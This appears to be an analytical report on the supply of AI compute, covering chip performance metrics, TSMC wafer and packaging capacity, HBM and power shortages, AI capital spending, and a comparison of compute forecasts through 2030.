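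This problem affects estimates of the world's AI compute less. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit operations, so they already exclude the speedup from 4-bit arithmetic. The 2.5-fold yearly growth in new compute since 2024 would not slow just because chipmakers failed to go below 4 bits.

### Why FLOP/s mislead for inference

Running a trained model, called inference, has two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all the user's input at once. It can read each weight from memory once and use it for many tokens (words or pieces of words), so arithmetic speed limits how fast this stage runs. In the second, decoding, the model produces its answer one token at a time. The chip must read the weights again for every token, and when serving a single user, it uses each weight only once per read.

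The H100 can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second but read only 3.4 × 10¹² bytes from memory, a ratio of about 590 operations per byte. Decoding for one user takes two operations per 8-bit weight, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic circuits would be in use about 0.3% of the time. Serving many users together raises that share, because the chip can apply each weight it reads to all of their requests. The H100 would need about 290 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic circuits fully in use, and Blackwell Ultra, with 4-bit weights, would need about 470. Rubin would need about 400, because its memory bandwidth has grown faster than its arithmetic speed.

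Faster arithmetic can therefore leave decoding speed unchanged. Epoch AI lists 720 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second for Nvidia's GB200 rack and 1,080 × 10¹⁵ for the newer GB300 rack, an increase of 50%, but both racks read memory at 576 TB/s. The GB300 rack has 54% more memory capacity, which lets it serve more users or longer conversations.

Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than computing performance for years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that bandwidth doubled about every 4.1 years, while performance doubled every 2.3 years. At those rates, performance would rise 20-fold in a decade and bandwidth 5.4-fold.

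AI agents put even more strain on memory. An agent works through many steps, each adding text that the model must take into account in the next. To avoid processing that text again, the system stores intermediate results in the KV cache. Each user needs a separate cache, so users can't share one read of it as they can with the weights. SemiAnalysis explains that long sessions can fill the HBM, forcing systems to move parts of the cache to slower memory or to other machines. Speed then also depends on the links between chips.

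Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index of November 2026 accounts for these differences (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) applied the index to chip sales to get the 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run agents, compared with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute. Each unit of 8-bit compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

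That extra factor of 1.8 is larger than the 1.2-fold density gain TSMC promises for the step from N2 to A14. But the index is an estimate for one kind of work, and tasks that mostly need arithmetic would benefit less.

Nvidia reports far larger gains, with a Rubin rack doing up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as a GB300 rack (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). Nvidia measured this by replaying recorded coding sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. SemiAnalysis, which designed the test, had not yet reviewed the results.

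Rubin has only 2.3 times the peak 4-bit speed of Blackwell Ultra and 2.75 times the memory bandwidth, so the hardware ratings alone can't explain a factor of 30. Much of the difference is probably because the figure is "up to" 30, which describes the most favorable case. A system can respond faster to each user if it serves fewer users at once. At a response speed the older rack can barely reach, it can serve very few users, so the newer rack's advantage looks very large. The gap should be smaller at lower speeds.

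Software also changes the results. Dally says Nvidia's engineers made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on a standard set of tests within six months of its first results, without changing the hardware. Comparisons between new and old chips therefore depend on how long engineers have had to tune the software for each.

### Whether Moore's Law is dead

More Than Moore describes an industry divided over Moore's Law. Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls it dead, and Huawei partly agrees, mainly because it can't buy the newest tools. AMD and Intel say Moore's Law continues. More Than Moore puts IBM on their side because of IBM's work on nanosheets and NanoStack.

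The two sides mean different things by Moore's Law. Huang declared it over in 2022 because, he said, chipmakers could no longer double performance at the same price every year and a half. Dally, who calls the law "largely dead", is referring to energy efficiency and the spacing of wires. More Than Moore defines it as improvement in transistor density, which IBM promises to double with NanoStack. Intel's engineers also meant density when they wrote that stacked transistors would take the law "to new heights".

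Nvidia's own chips can support either view, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Change | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package | 4.2-fold from H100 to Rubin | 1.9 |
| Transistors per area | About 2.1-fold from H100 to Rubin | 3.7 |
| Performance per watt from process technology | 3-fold from K20X to B200 | 7.6 |

Transistors per package have kept up with the traditional doubling every two years, but half of that increase comes from adding a second die. Transistor density is still improving, at about half the traditional pace. The energy savings from shrinking transistors have slowed the most, as expected after the end of Dennard scaling.

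None of these measures tests Huang's claim about cost. Performance per dollar has continued to rise, but better designs and shorter number formats can raise it even if each transistor costs as much as before. Companies also have reasons to prefer one definition of Moore's law. Nvidia sells chip designs and benefits if customers believe that design matters most, while Intel and IBM want customers for their manufacturing technology. Kevin Zhang, a senior executive at TSMC, told More Than Moore "I don't care" when asked about the law.

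Density is the most useful of these measures for estimating how much compute a fixed supply of wafers can provide. Even under IBM's plans, density would grow more slowly than the traditional law predicts, since NanoStack would double IBM's 2nm density at least five and a half years after the 2nm generation entered production.

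## How many AI chips can be made, powered and paid for

Denser transistors and better designs raise the compute from each wafer, but AI companies have gained more from using more wafers. According to TrendForce, TSMC expected demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 82% a year. Keeping up that pace takes more lithography machines, factories, packaging lines, memory, electricity and money, and a shortage of any one of them can hold back the rest.

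### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

Most designers of AI chips don't publish how many they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI estimates sales for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together supply most of the world's AI compute.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia and AMD sold by taking their reported revenue, estimating how much of it came from each chip, and dividing by the chip's likely price. In the first quarter of 2024, AMD's data-centre division earned $2.34 billion, of which Epoch AI attributes about 30%, or $0.7 billion, to AI chips. Its sales table lists 34,000 MI300Xs for that quarter at an average of $12,500 each, or about $430 million in total. The price could have been anywhere from $10,000 to $15,000, and AMD doesn't say how sales split between models, so Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 25,000 to 47,000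 chips.

The other three companies need different methods. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so You and colleagues divide Google's estimated payments by a chip price calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, they assume that the about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two data-centre campuses are roughly half of all Trainium2s, which gives a total of 2 to 3 million. For Huawei, they combine outside analysts' estimates.

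The upper end of a typical 90% range for AI compute is about twice the lower end, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's ranges are narrower because the company has disclosed some of its shipments. Since Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total, estimates of the world's AI compute are more precise than estimates of any smaller company's share. Growth rates are also more reliable than totals, because a price estimate that is always 20% too low distorts every quarter's total by the same proportion.

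### Growth since 2024

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You, October 2026) reports that quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but this second slowdown is not statistically significant (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It may only be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any revenue from Rubin in the quarter that ended in July, according to Epoch AI.

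Single quarters can also mislead in the other direction. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. The newer chips were also about 20% more powerful on average, so the total compute shipped doubled in three months.

An older Epoch AI figure looks more optimistic but measures something else. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. Growth has since slowed to about 2.6-fold a year. If total capacity started 2026 at 15 million H100-equivalents and grows at that rate, it will reach about 39 million by the end of the year, an increase of 24 million.

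Because chips improve, compute can keep growing 2.5-fold a year without wafers, power and spending growing as fast. If operations per joule rise by 29 to 40% a year, the power for new chips has to grow by 79 to 94%. If performance per dollar rises by 32 to 49%, spending has to grow by 68 to 89%. Demand for AI wafers has been growing by 82% a year. Wafers, power and spending therefore all have to grow by roughly 80% a year.

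### EUV machines

Every leading-edge wafer passes through EUV lithography machines, which only ASML makes. TrendForce puts the price of one at more than $150 million. A hundred of them would cost at least $15 billion, about a quarter of the $60 to 64 billion that TSMC plans to invest in 2026, so price alone would not stop TSMC from buying more.

Delivery is the harder problem. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in October that chipmaking equipment was in short supply and that TSMC was planning its needs with suppliers well in advance, according to 张. Memory makers also need EUV machines, and their customers are so short of HBM that some have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's machines, Epoch AI reports. If logic and memory factories both expand faster, ASML's output of EUV machines could limit both.

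TSMC is converting 5nm production lines to 3nm and shifting work between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm factories, which lets it make some extra 3nm wafers with machines it already has. Converting a line reduces capacity for the older node, so it helps AI most when demand for older chips is weak.

### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC expects its 2nm capacity, including A16, to grow by 70% a year between 2026 and 2028, or 2.9-fold over the two years. In October, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said this capacity would more than double in 2027. If both figures hold, it can grow by no more than about 45% in 2028.

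TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reports that five 2nm factories are starting up in 2026, which TSMC calls the fastest expansion in its history. TSMC plans to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. It is also considering a site in Texas. It has discussed using capacity at Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk, but TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, insists that TSMC would have to run any joint factory.

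AI chips currently depend more on 3nm, where supply is tight. TSMC used to stop adding capacity once a node reached its target, but in April 2026 Wei announced an exception for 3nm, according to TrendForce. New 3nm factories are due to start volume production in Tainan, southern Taiwan, in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona in the third quarter.

In October TSMC announced another 3nm factory in Tainan, with production planned for the first half of 2028. That gap of 15 to 20 months is a useful guide to how quickly TSMC can respond to demand for a node it has already developed. The delays are much shorter once a factory is running. Epoch AI assumes that foundries make logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before it ships.

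AI companies can also get more wafers by outbidding other buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3nm to 5nm for chips shipped in 2025, and that the four largest US designers of AI chips used about 12% of them. If total output grows by 25% a year and AI's use by 80%, AI would take 36% of these wafers in 2028 and 74% in 2030. The wafers would not run out before 2030, but phone and computer makers would have to give up a large share of them.

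AI companies may be able to take over fewer wafers from other products than AI's 12% share suggests. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, server processors and networking chips, accounted for 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones accounted for 21%. AI data centres need more server processors and networking chips as they grow, so AI companies can't simply take over the wafers those products now use.

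### Packaging

Advanced packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC has since expanded its CoWoS capacity very quickly.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (expected) | 120,000–140,000 |

The figure for 2026 comes from a Taiwanese newspaper report that TrendForce summarised in June. Outside packaging companies could add another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. The report put the CoWoS shortage at about 20% of demand. Investors quoted in it expected the shortage to fall to about 10% by the end of 2026 and further in 2027.

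Chang and Chao give TSMC's growth through 2027 as more than 80% a year, but according to TrendForce this is an average that starts in 2022, so most of the period has already passed. Investors expect capacity to rise 54%, from about 1.3 million units in 2026 to 2 million in 2027.

Packaging is easier to expand than logic because it doesn't need EUV machines. TSMC also says that more than 98% of its current 5.5-reticle packages work, so it wastes few of the chips it packages.

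### HBM

Memory became the main bottleneck in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. All three suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have effectively sold out. Micron estimates that HBM sales rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but some of that increase may reflect higher prices rather than more memory.

US export controls freed some high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for buyers outside China. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new rules closed that market. But newer chips need much more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288GB, more than twice the H200's capacity. By the second half of 2025, the four US designers were using nearly all the world's HBM.

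The shortage already affects chip design. The reported cuts to Rubin Ultra's memory would let Nvidia make more processors from the same supply of HBM, though each would hold less data.

### What an AI chip costs to make

The four US designers spent $22 billion on components for AI chips in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. The ranges in Epoch AI's breakdown below come from setting one component's cost at one extreme and all the others at the opposite extreme.

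| Component | Share in early 2024 | Share at the end of 2025 | Range at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | 9–22% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% | 9–19% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% | 7–12% |

Foundries don't publish wafer prices by node, but Epoch AI's estimates imply an average of roughly $17,500 per wafer in 2025, when AI chips used about 400,000 wafers and their logic dies cost about $7 billion. This average covers 3nm to 5nm and depends on the wafer prices that Epoch AI assumed.

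The cost of a transistor is the price of the wafer divided by the number of transistors in all its working dies. A14 will be about 20% denser than N2, so if an N2 wafer cost $17,500, an A14 wafer could cost up to $21,000 before each transistor became more expensive. If the share of working dies also fell from 70% to 60%, as can happen early in a node's life, a wafer price of $18,000, about 3% more than N2's, would be enough to cancel the density gain.

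A16 is at most 10% denser than N2P, so each transistor would cost more if the wafer price rose by more than 10%. A16 also requires extra work on the back of the wafer, so customers will probably buy it for its lower power use rather than for cheaper transistors.

TSMC's accounts suggest that chips on new nodes are expensive to make at first. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the fall in TSMC's gross margin to larger shipments of 2nm chips. The margin fell by 1.3 percentage points, to 66.4%, as 2nm rose from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue. If 2nm caused the whole drop, TSMC spent about 58 cents to make each dollar's worth of 2nm wafers, compared with 32 cents for other wafers.

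That gap should narrow as yields improve, so transistors may not stay more expensive at 2nm. TSMC's high margins also mean that its prices reflect its bargaining power as well as its costs. The cost per transistor may therefore still be falling, but clearly not as fast as it did when density doubled with every node.

A rise in the cost per transistor matters less for AI chips than for phones. If a wafer cost 50% more and held 20% more transistors, each transistor would cost 25% more. But logic is only 13% of an AI chip's component cost, so a chip with the same number of transistors would cost about 3% more to make. An estimate by You and colleagues puts the production cost of Nvidia's B200 at only about $6,000, while the older and simpler H100 sells for more than $20,000. Nvidia can therefore absorb a large rise in wafer prices that would hurt a maker of cheap phones.

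A denser node can increase the supply of compute even when its transistors cost more. If wafers are scarce, fitting more transistors on each one is valuable at almost any price, but denser logic adds much less compute when memory is scarce.

### Electric power

An AI data centre draws about twice the maximum rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also use power. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have disclosed its total power capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* converts these figures into compute.

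| End of year | OpenAI's power (GW) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million | 1.1 |

The 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by January 2026 would need about 17 gigawatts at 1.1 kilowatts each. This fits Epoch AI's statement in *AI data centers* that AI draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as the state of New York.

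Forecasters expect power supply to grow much more slowly than the compute trend requires. The property company JLL expects the capacity of all data centres, including those that don't run AI, to grow from 103 to 200 gigawatts by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*. If AI's power use grew by 80% a year from 17 gigawatts, it would reach 99 gigawatts by the end of 2028. That increase of 82 gigawatts would use about 85% of the capacity JLL expects all data centres to add by 2030.

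*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports a similar forecast from the International Energy Agency, which counted 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. At OpenAI's ratio for 2025, these sites could run about 45 million H100-equivalents. Newer chips would get more compute from the same power.

These forecasts estimate what companies will build and use, not the physical limits. AI companies have repeatedly built large sites quickly. Epoch AI finds that the compute in the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But finding power for hundreds of sites is harder than building one record-sized site in a favourable place.

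### Money

AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, which argues that much faster growth in compute would require dramatic economic changes. Even the current growth in compute would be difficult to pay for. If sustaining it requires spending to grow by 68 to 89% a year, spending would reach $2.8 to 3.6 trillion in 2028.

The largest buyers have kept up so far. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totaled about $410 billion in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported, and their plans for 2026 total as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune (October 2026). That would be an increase of up to 80%. But in June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would have to cover the difference with savings, loans or money from investors.

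The same five companies have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October 2026. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Spread over many years, this money would not pay for the growth that the compute trend requires in 2028.

The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026). Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and can make lenders more careful, but they don't cancel signed contracts or stop work on factories that are nearly finished. A lasting loss of investor confidence would therefore affect chip supply in early 2027 less than new orders and the factories planned for 2028 and later.

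When TSMC reported its results in mid-October, before most of the fall, it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% and left its investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). At the time, analysts' forecasts for its 2027 investment averaged about $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs predicting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

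Continued investment depends on demand for AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy times and OpenAI began to close its video service, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

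In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans argues that the shortage is temporary. He notes that the surge in demand in early 2026 came from software development alone, while a trillion dollars or more of new data centres is on the way and models are becoming cheaper to run. If he is right that AI models will become a low-margin commodity, their developers may struggle to earn enough to justify trillions more in spending, and funding would then run short before the supply of chips did.

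### Which shortage comes next

Memory is now the scarcest input, and 3nm wafers are also in short supply. There is less agreement about what will limit growth by 2028. Most published plans and forecasts are for growth of less than 80% a year.

| Input | Expected growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 2nm and A16 capacity | 70% a year | 2026–28 |
| TSMC's CoWoS capacity | About 54% | 2026–27 |
| TSMC's investment | About 20% | 2026–27 |
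| Power capacity of all data centres | 14–18% a year | To 2030 |

Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as chips such as Rubin move to 3nm. Morales argues that power grids, not chips, are already the bottleneck. TSMC disagrees. Wei said the company had sent its own teams to check construction and electricity supply at US data centres and that the results were good. TSMC benefits when investors believe in AI demand, but it would lose a lot of money if it built factories for chips that customers couldn't power.

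Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the main shortage is of chips, not power. If power were the main constraint, chips would pile up and memory orders would weaken. Instead, memory makers have sold out, and TSMC's inventory fell from 87 to 82 days of sales in the third quarter. Finished chips could still be waiting in customers' warehouses, which these figures don't cover.

By 2028, power and money look more likely than wafers to limit growth. AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers, but most of the electricity they need has to come from new power plants and grid connections, and most of the money has to come from outside their own cash flow. Better energy efficiency would ease both problems, so the 25 to 30% power saving from a node such as A14 could matter more than its density.

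### China's separate supply chain

About 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. China's share includes chips imported from Nvidia, so its own industry supplies less than that.

You et al. estimate that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, equivalent to 530,000 H100s, up from 180,000 in 2024. Google's TPU shipments in one quarter of 2026 were nearly four times Huawei's 2025 total. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the compute of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

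Even this output depended partly on imports. Until the US tightened its export controls, Huawei got logic dies from TSMC and HBM from abroad. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's production for 2025 at only 200,000 chips, perhaps because it counted just those made entirely in China. If so, Huawei's output could stall once the company runs out of imported parts, unless Chinese factories can replace them.

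Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double production of its main AI chip in 2026. If Huawei's total output also doubled, to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, it would make up 4 to 5% of the 24 million added worldwide. If Huawei then tripled its output every year, and output elsewhere kept growing 2.5-fold a year, its share would rise to about 9% in 2030.

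## How forecasts of AI compute to 2030 treat chip progress

Any forecast of AI compute must assume how many chips factories will make and how much computing each chip will do. Most forecasts are clearer about the first assumption than the second, because they combine denser transistors, better design and sometimes larger chips into a single rate of improvement. A late A14 or an early CFET would change a forecast less if denser transistors account for a smaller share of that rate.

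### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass humans during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the same work, estimates how much hardware would exist by then. This estimate depends little on the scenario's claims about what AI will be able to do.

Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Chip efficiency would contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and chip production a factor of 1.65.

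| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made (million H100-sized chips) | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Compute made (million H100-equivalents) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total stock at year's end (million H100-equivalents) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

Efficiency here means compute per unit of chip area, so larger dies don't count as progress. Dean checked the annual rate of 1.35 against Nvidia's plans. From the H100 to Rubin, Dean expected speed to rise sixfold and die area 2.4-fold, a 2.5-fold gain per unit of area in three years. The move from TSMC's N4 process to N3 accounted for a factor of 1.7 and everything else for a factor of about 1.5, so transistors contributed more than half of the expected gain.

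Rubin turned out much as Dean expected. It has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell Ultra in about the same area, close to the 1.7 Dean predicted. Dean also expected Nvidia to make the chip 1.2 times larger, but it did not. Dean gave other improvements a factor of only 1.1, and they contributed about 1.4 at 4-bit precision, though Dean's figures were for 16-bit arithmetic.

Sales have also stayed close to the forecast. Dean forecast a total of 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted more than 15 million. Dean expected another 25 million in 2026, and the current growth rate implies 24 million. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) judged compute growth "mostly on pace", with the possible exception of the largest training run, which may not have grown at all since early 2025. AI 2027's quantitative predictions as a whole were coming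 true more slowly, at about 65% of the expected speed.

Dean was less successful in predicting shortages. Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit production until 2027 and thought wafers were very unlikely to do so. Dean estimated that AI accelerators used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's 5nm and 3nm lines in 2023. Two doublings would make that 12% in 2025, the same share that Epoch AI estimates for the four largest US designers. But 3nm wafers were already in short supply in 2026 because the newest AI chips all need that node, and a share averaged over both nodes doesn't show a shortage at one of them.

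Dean expected a lack of wafers to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If efficiency kept rising 1.35-fold a year, the amount of compute made each year would grow 1.7-fold. Better chips would account for 57% of that growth, measured in doublings, up from 37% before the slowdown.

That would make the 1.35 rate more important while it also becomes harder to sustain. In Dean's breakdown, changes other than the new manufacturing process improved efficiency by about 14% a year. TSMC promises a much smaller gain from the move to A14 than Nvidia got from the move to N3. If manufacturing contributes only 10% a year, chip designers would have to improve efficiency by 23% a year to keep the total rate at 1.35.

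### Epoch AI's forecasts

Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that a single training run could use up to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade, 10,000 times as many as it estimated for GPT-4. Epoch expected power to become the limit first, followed by chip production.

Chip progress matters most in its power estimate, which starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts of power:

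1. The 2030 run needs 5,000 times as much computation.
2. Chips do 28% more operations per joule each year, which makes them about 4 times as efficient by 2030.
3. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles efficiency again.
4. The run lasts three times as long, so it needs a third of the power at any moment.
5. Together these savings come to a factor of 24, so power has to rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts.

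Without the second step, the run would need about 22 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected the best-supplied US company to have about 8 gigawatts for such a run, so the conclusion depended on chips continuing to become more efficient.

The estimate of chip supply depended much less on transistors. Epoch AI expected GPU die production to grow by 30 to 100% a year, although leading-edge wafer production would grow by only 5 to 20%. GPU makers would make up the difference by taking a larger share of wafers. By 2030, one developer could have about 100 million H100-equivalents for training, with a range of 20 to 400 million. A 1.5-fold gain in density is small compared with that twentyfold range.

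Several inputs to Epoch AI's forecast now look low. TSMC was planning to expand packaging by 60% a year, but its CoWoS capacity nearly doubled in 2025 and is on course to do so again in 2026. Epoch AI also expected AI data centres in the United States to reach about 30 gigawatts by 2030, up from 3 gigawatts in North America at the end of 2023. By one estimate, AI data centres worldwide had already reached 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, and most AI compute is in the United States.

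In Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, installed capacity grows 2.3-fold a year while AI's energy demand grows 1.6-fold. If both rates described the same chips, those chips would have to do 44% more work per joule each year, slightly above the 29 to 40% that Epoch AI has measured. Epoch AI found no single compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030, but named weaker investor confidence, tight regulation, supply shortages and automated research as the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend.

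Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecasts slower growth. Larger clusters take longer to plan and build, and investors who are unsure of their returns will want to see results from one cluster before paying for the next. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore takes longer than the last. This argument would hold even if transistors kept improving at the old rate.

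The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers chip production unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing at current rates until 2030, if investment continues. It expects those runs to use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI's 2024 work gives the same figure, so the two forecasts are probably not independent.

The forecast compute of a training run or leading company can also grow faster than the world's supply of chips. In Dean's forecast, the leading company's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, partly because its share of the total rises 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimated that a frontier training run used about 2.5% of installed capacity, so runs could grow faster than the total for several years. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power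 would grow 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and its compute would grow even faster.

### Forecasts from 2026

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) simply extends past trends. It multiplies a 1.5-fold yearly gain in compute per dollar by 2.5-fold yearly growth in spending, which gives almost fourfold growth a year. It attributes the gain in compute per dollar to "hardware manufacturing improvements", but much of the recent gain in AI chips came from shorter number formats and specialised circuits. If transistor density grew 10% a year, it would rise 1.5-fold in four years, while compute per dollar would rise fivefold at the paper's rate, so most of that gain would have to come from something other than smaller transistors.

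*Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of running self-driving cars from data centres, assumes that chip progress will slow. In its forecast, GPU performance initially grows 64% a year, and this rate falls gradually towards 10%, with half of the fall complete after 4.6 years. A GPU in 2030 would then be about 7 times as fast as Nvidia's B300 of 2025, compared with 12 times if growth stayed at 64%. The final rate of 10% happens to match the density gains in imec's roadmap. The starting rate looks too high, though, because the study treats the B300 as 3.8 times as fast as the H100. At 16 bits, the B300 is only about 2.5 times as fast, and it uses twice as much silicon.

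Goldman Sachs's *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), by contrast, holds the chip constant, with a baseline that uses the price and power of Nvidia's Rubin in every year. It adds up $7.6 trillion of spending on AI chips, data centres and power between 2026 and 2031, as yearly spending rises from $765 billion to $1.6 trillion. Lee and Greenbaum call this a scenario, not a forecast, and it is useful mainly for its spending path, which grows only 16% a year. If compute per dollar rose by 32 to 49% a year, as it has in the past, that spending would buy about 1.5 to 1.7 times as much compute each year as the year before.

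Several other forecasts are in gigawatts, so their headline figures leave out chip efficiency. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that global AI capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Growth slows to 25% a year by the end of that period, mainly because EUV machines are in short supply. The forecast assumes that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031. If all of them made AI chips from 2026 onwards, they could produce enough for 780 to 870 gigawatts, and half could produce enough for 390 to 430.

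An earlier draft by Europe 2031 gives the AI Futures Project's updated forecast as 300 gigawatts by 2030, down from the 435 implied by the group's 2025 forecast. The group lowered its forecast because of supply limits, including those on lithography machines, not because its view of transistors changed.

Bain's *Technology Report* forecasts demand of 200 gigawatts by 2030, and Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) is lower still, at 150 gigawatts. Structure Research describes this as a 66-fold increase, but from a base of only 2.3 gigawatts. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so that base must rest on a much narrower definition of capacity. From a base of 30 gigawatts, 150 would be a fivefold increase.

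Converting gigawatts into compute requires an assumption about how fast compute per watt will grow. Over five years, growth of 29% a year multiplies it by 3.6, and growth of 40% a year multiplies it by 5.4. Two forecasts with the same power supply could therefore differ in compute by a factor of 1.5, as much as if one used 200 gigawatts and the other 300 at the same efficiency.

| Forecast | Growth | Horizon | Chip progress | Main constraint |
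|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | GPU dies: 30–100% a year | 2030 | 28% a year more operations per joule | Power, then chip production |
| Dean, 2025 | Total compute: 2.25-fold a year | 2027 | 1.35-fold a year per chip area | Packaging and HBM; wafers after 2027 |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | Installed compute: 2.3-fold a year | 2030 | About 1.44-fold a year per joule, implied | None expected to stop growth |
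| *From AGI to ASI* | Spending × compute per dollar: 3.75-fold a year | Open | 1.5-fold a year per dollar | None in the calculation |
| *Can the Cloud Drive?* | Speed of one GPU: 64% a year, slowing towards 10% | 2040 | Same | Chip progress |
| Lee and Greenbaum | Spending: 16% a year | 2031 | None; Rubin in every year | Spending path taken from expected Nvidia sales |
| Europe 2031 | Power: about 12-fold in total | 2031 | Not separate | EUV machines |

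Some studies of demand include no limit on supply. *Measured from the feed* (2026) includes a scenario in which AI video grows 60-fold between 2026 and 2030 and the number of GPUs grows with it. It acknowledges that packaging and memory would probably run short first.

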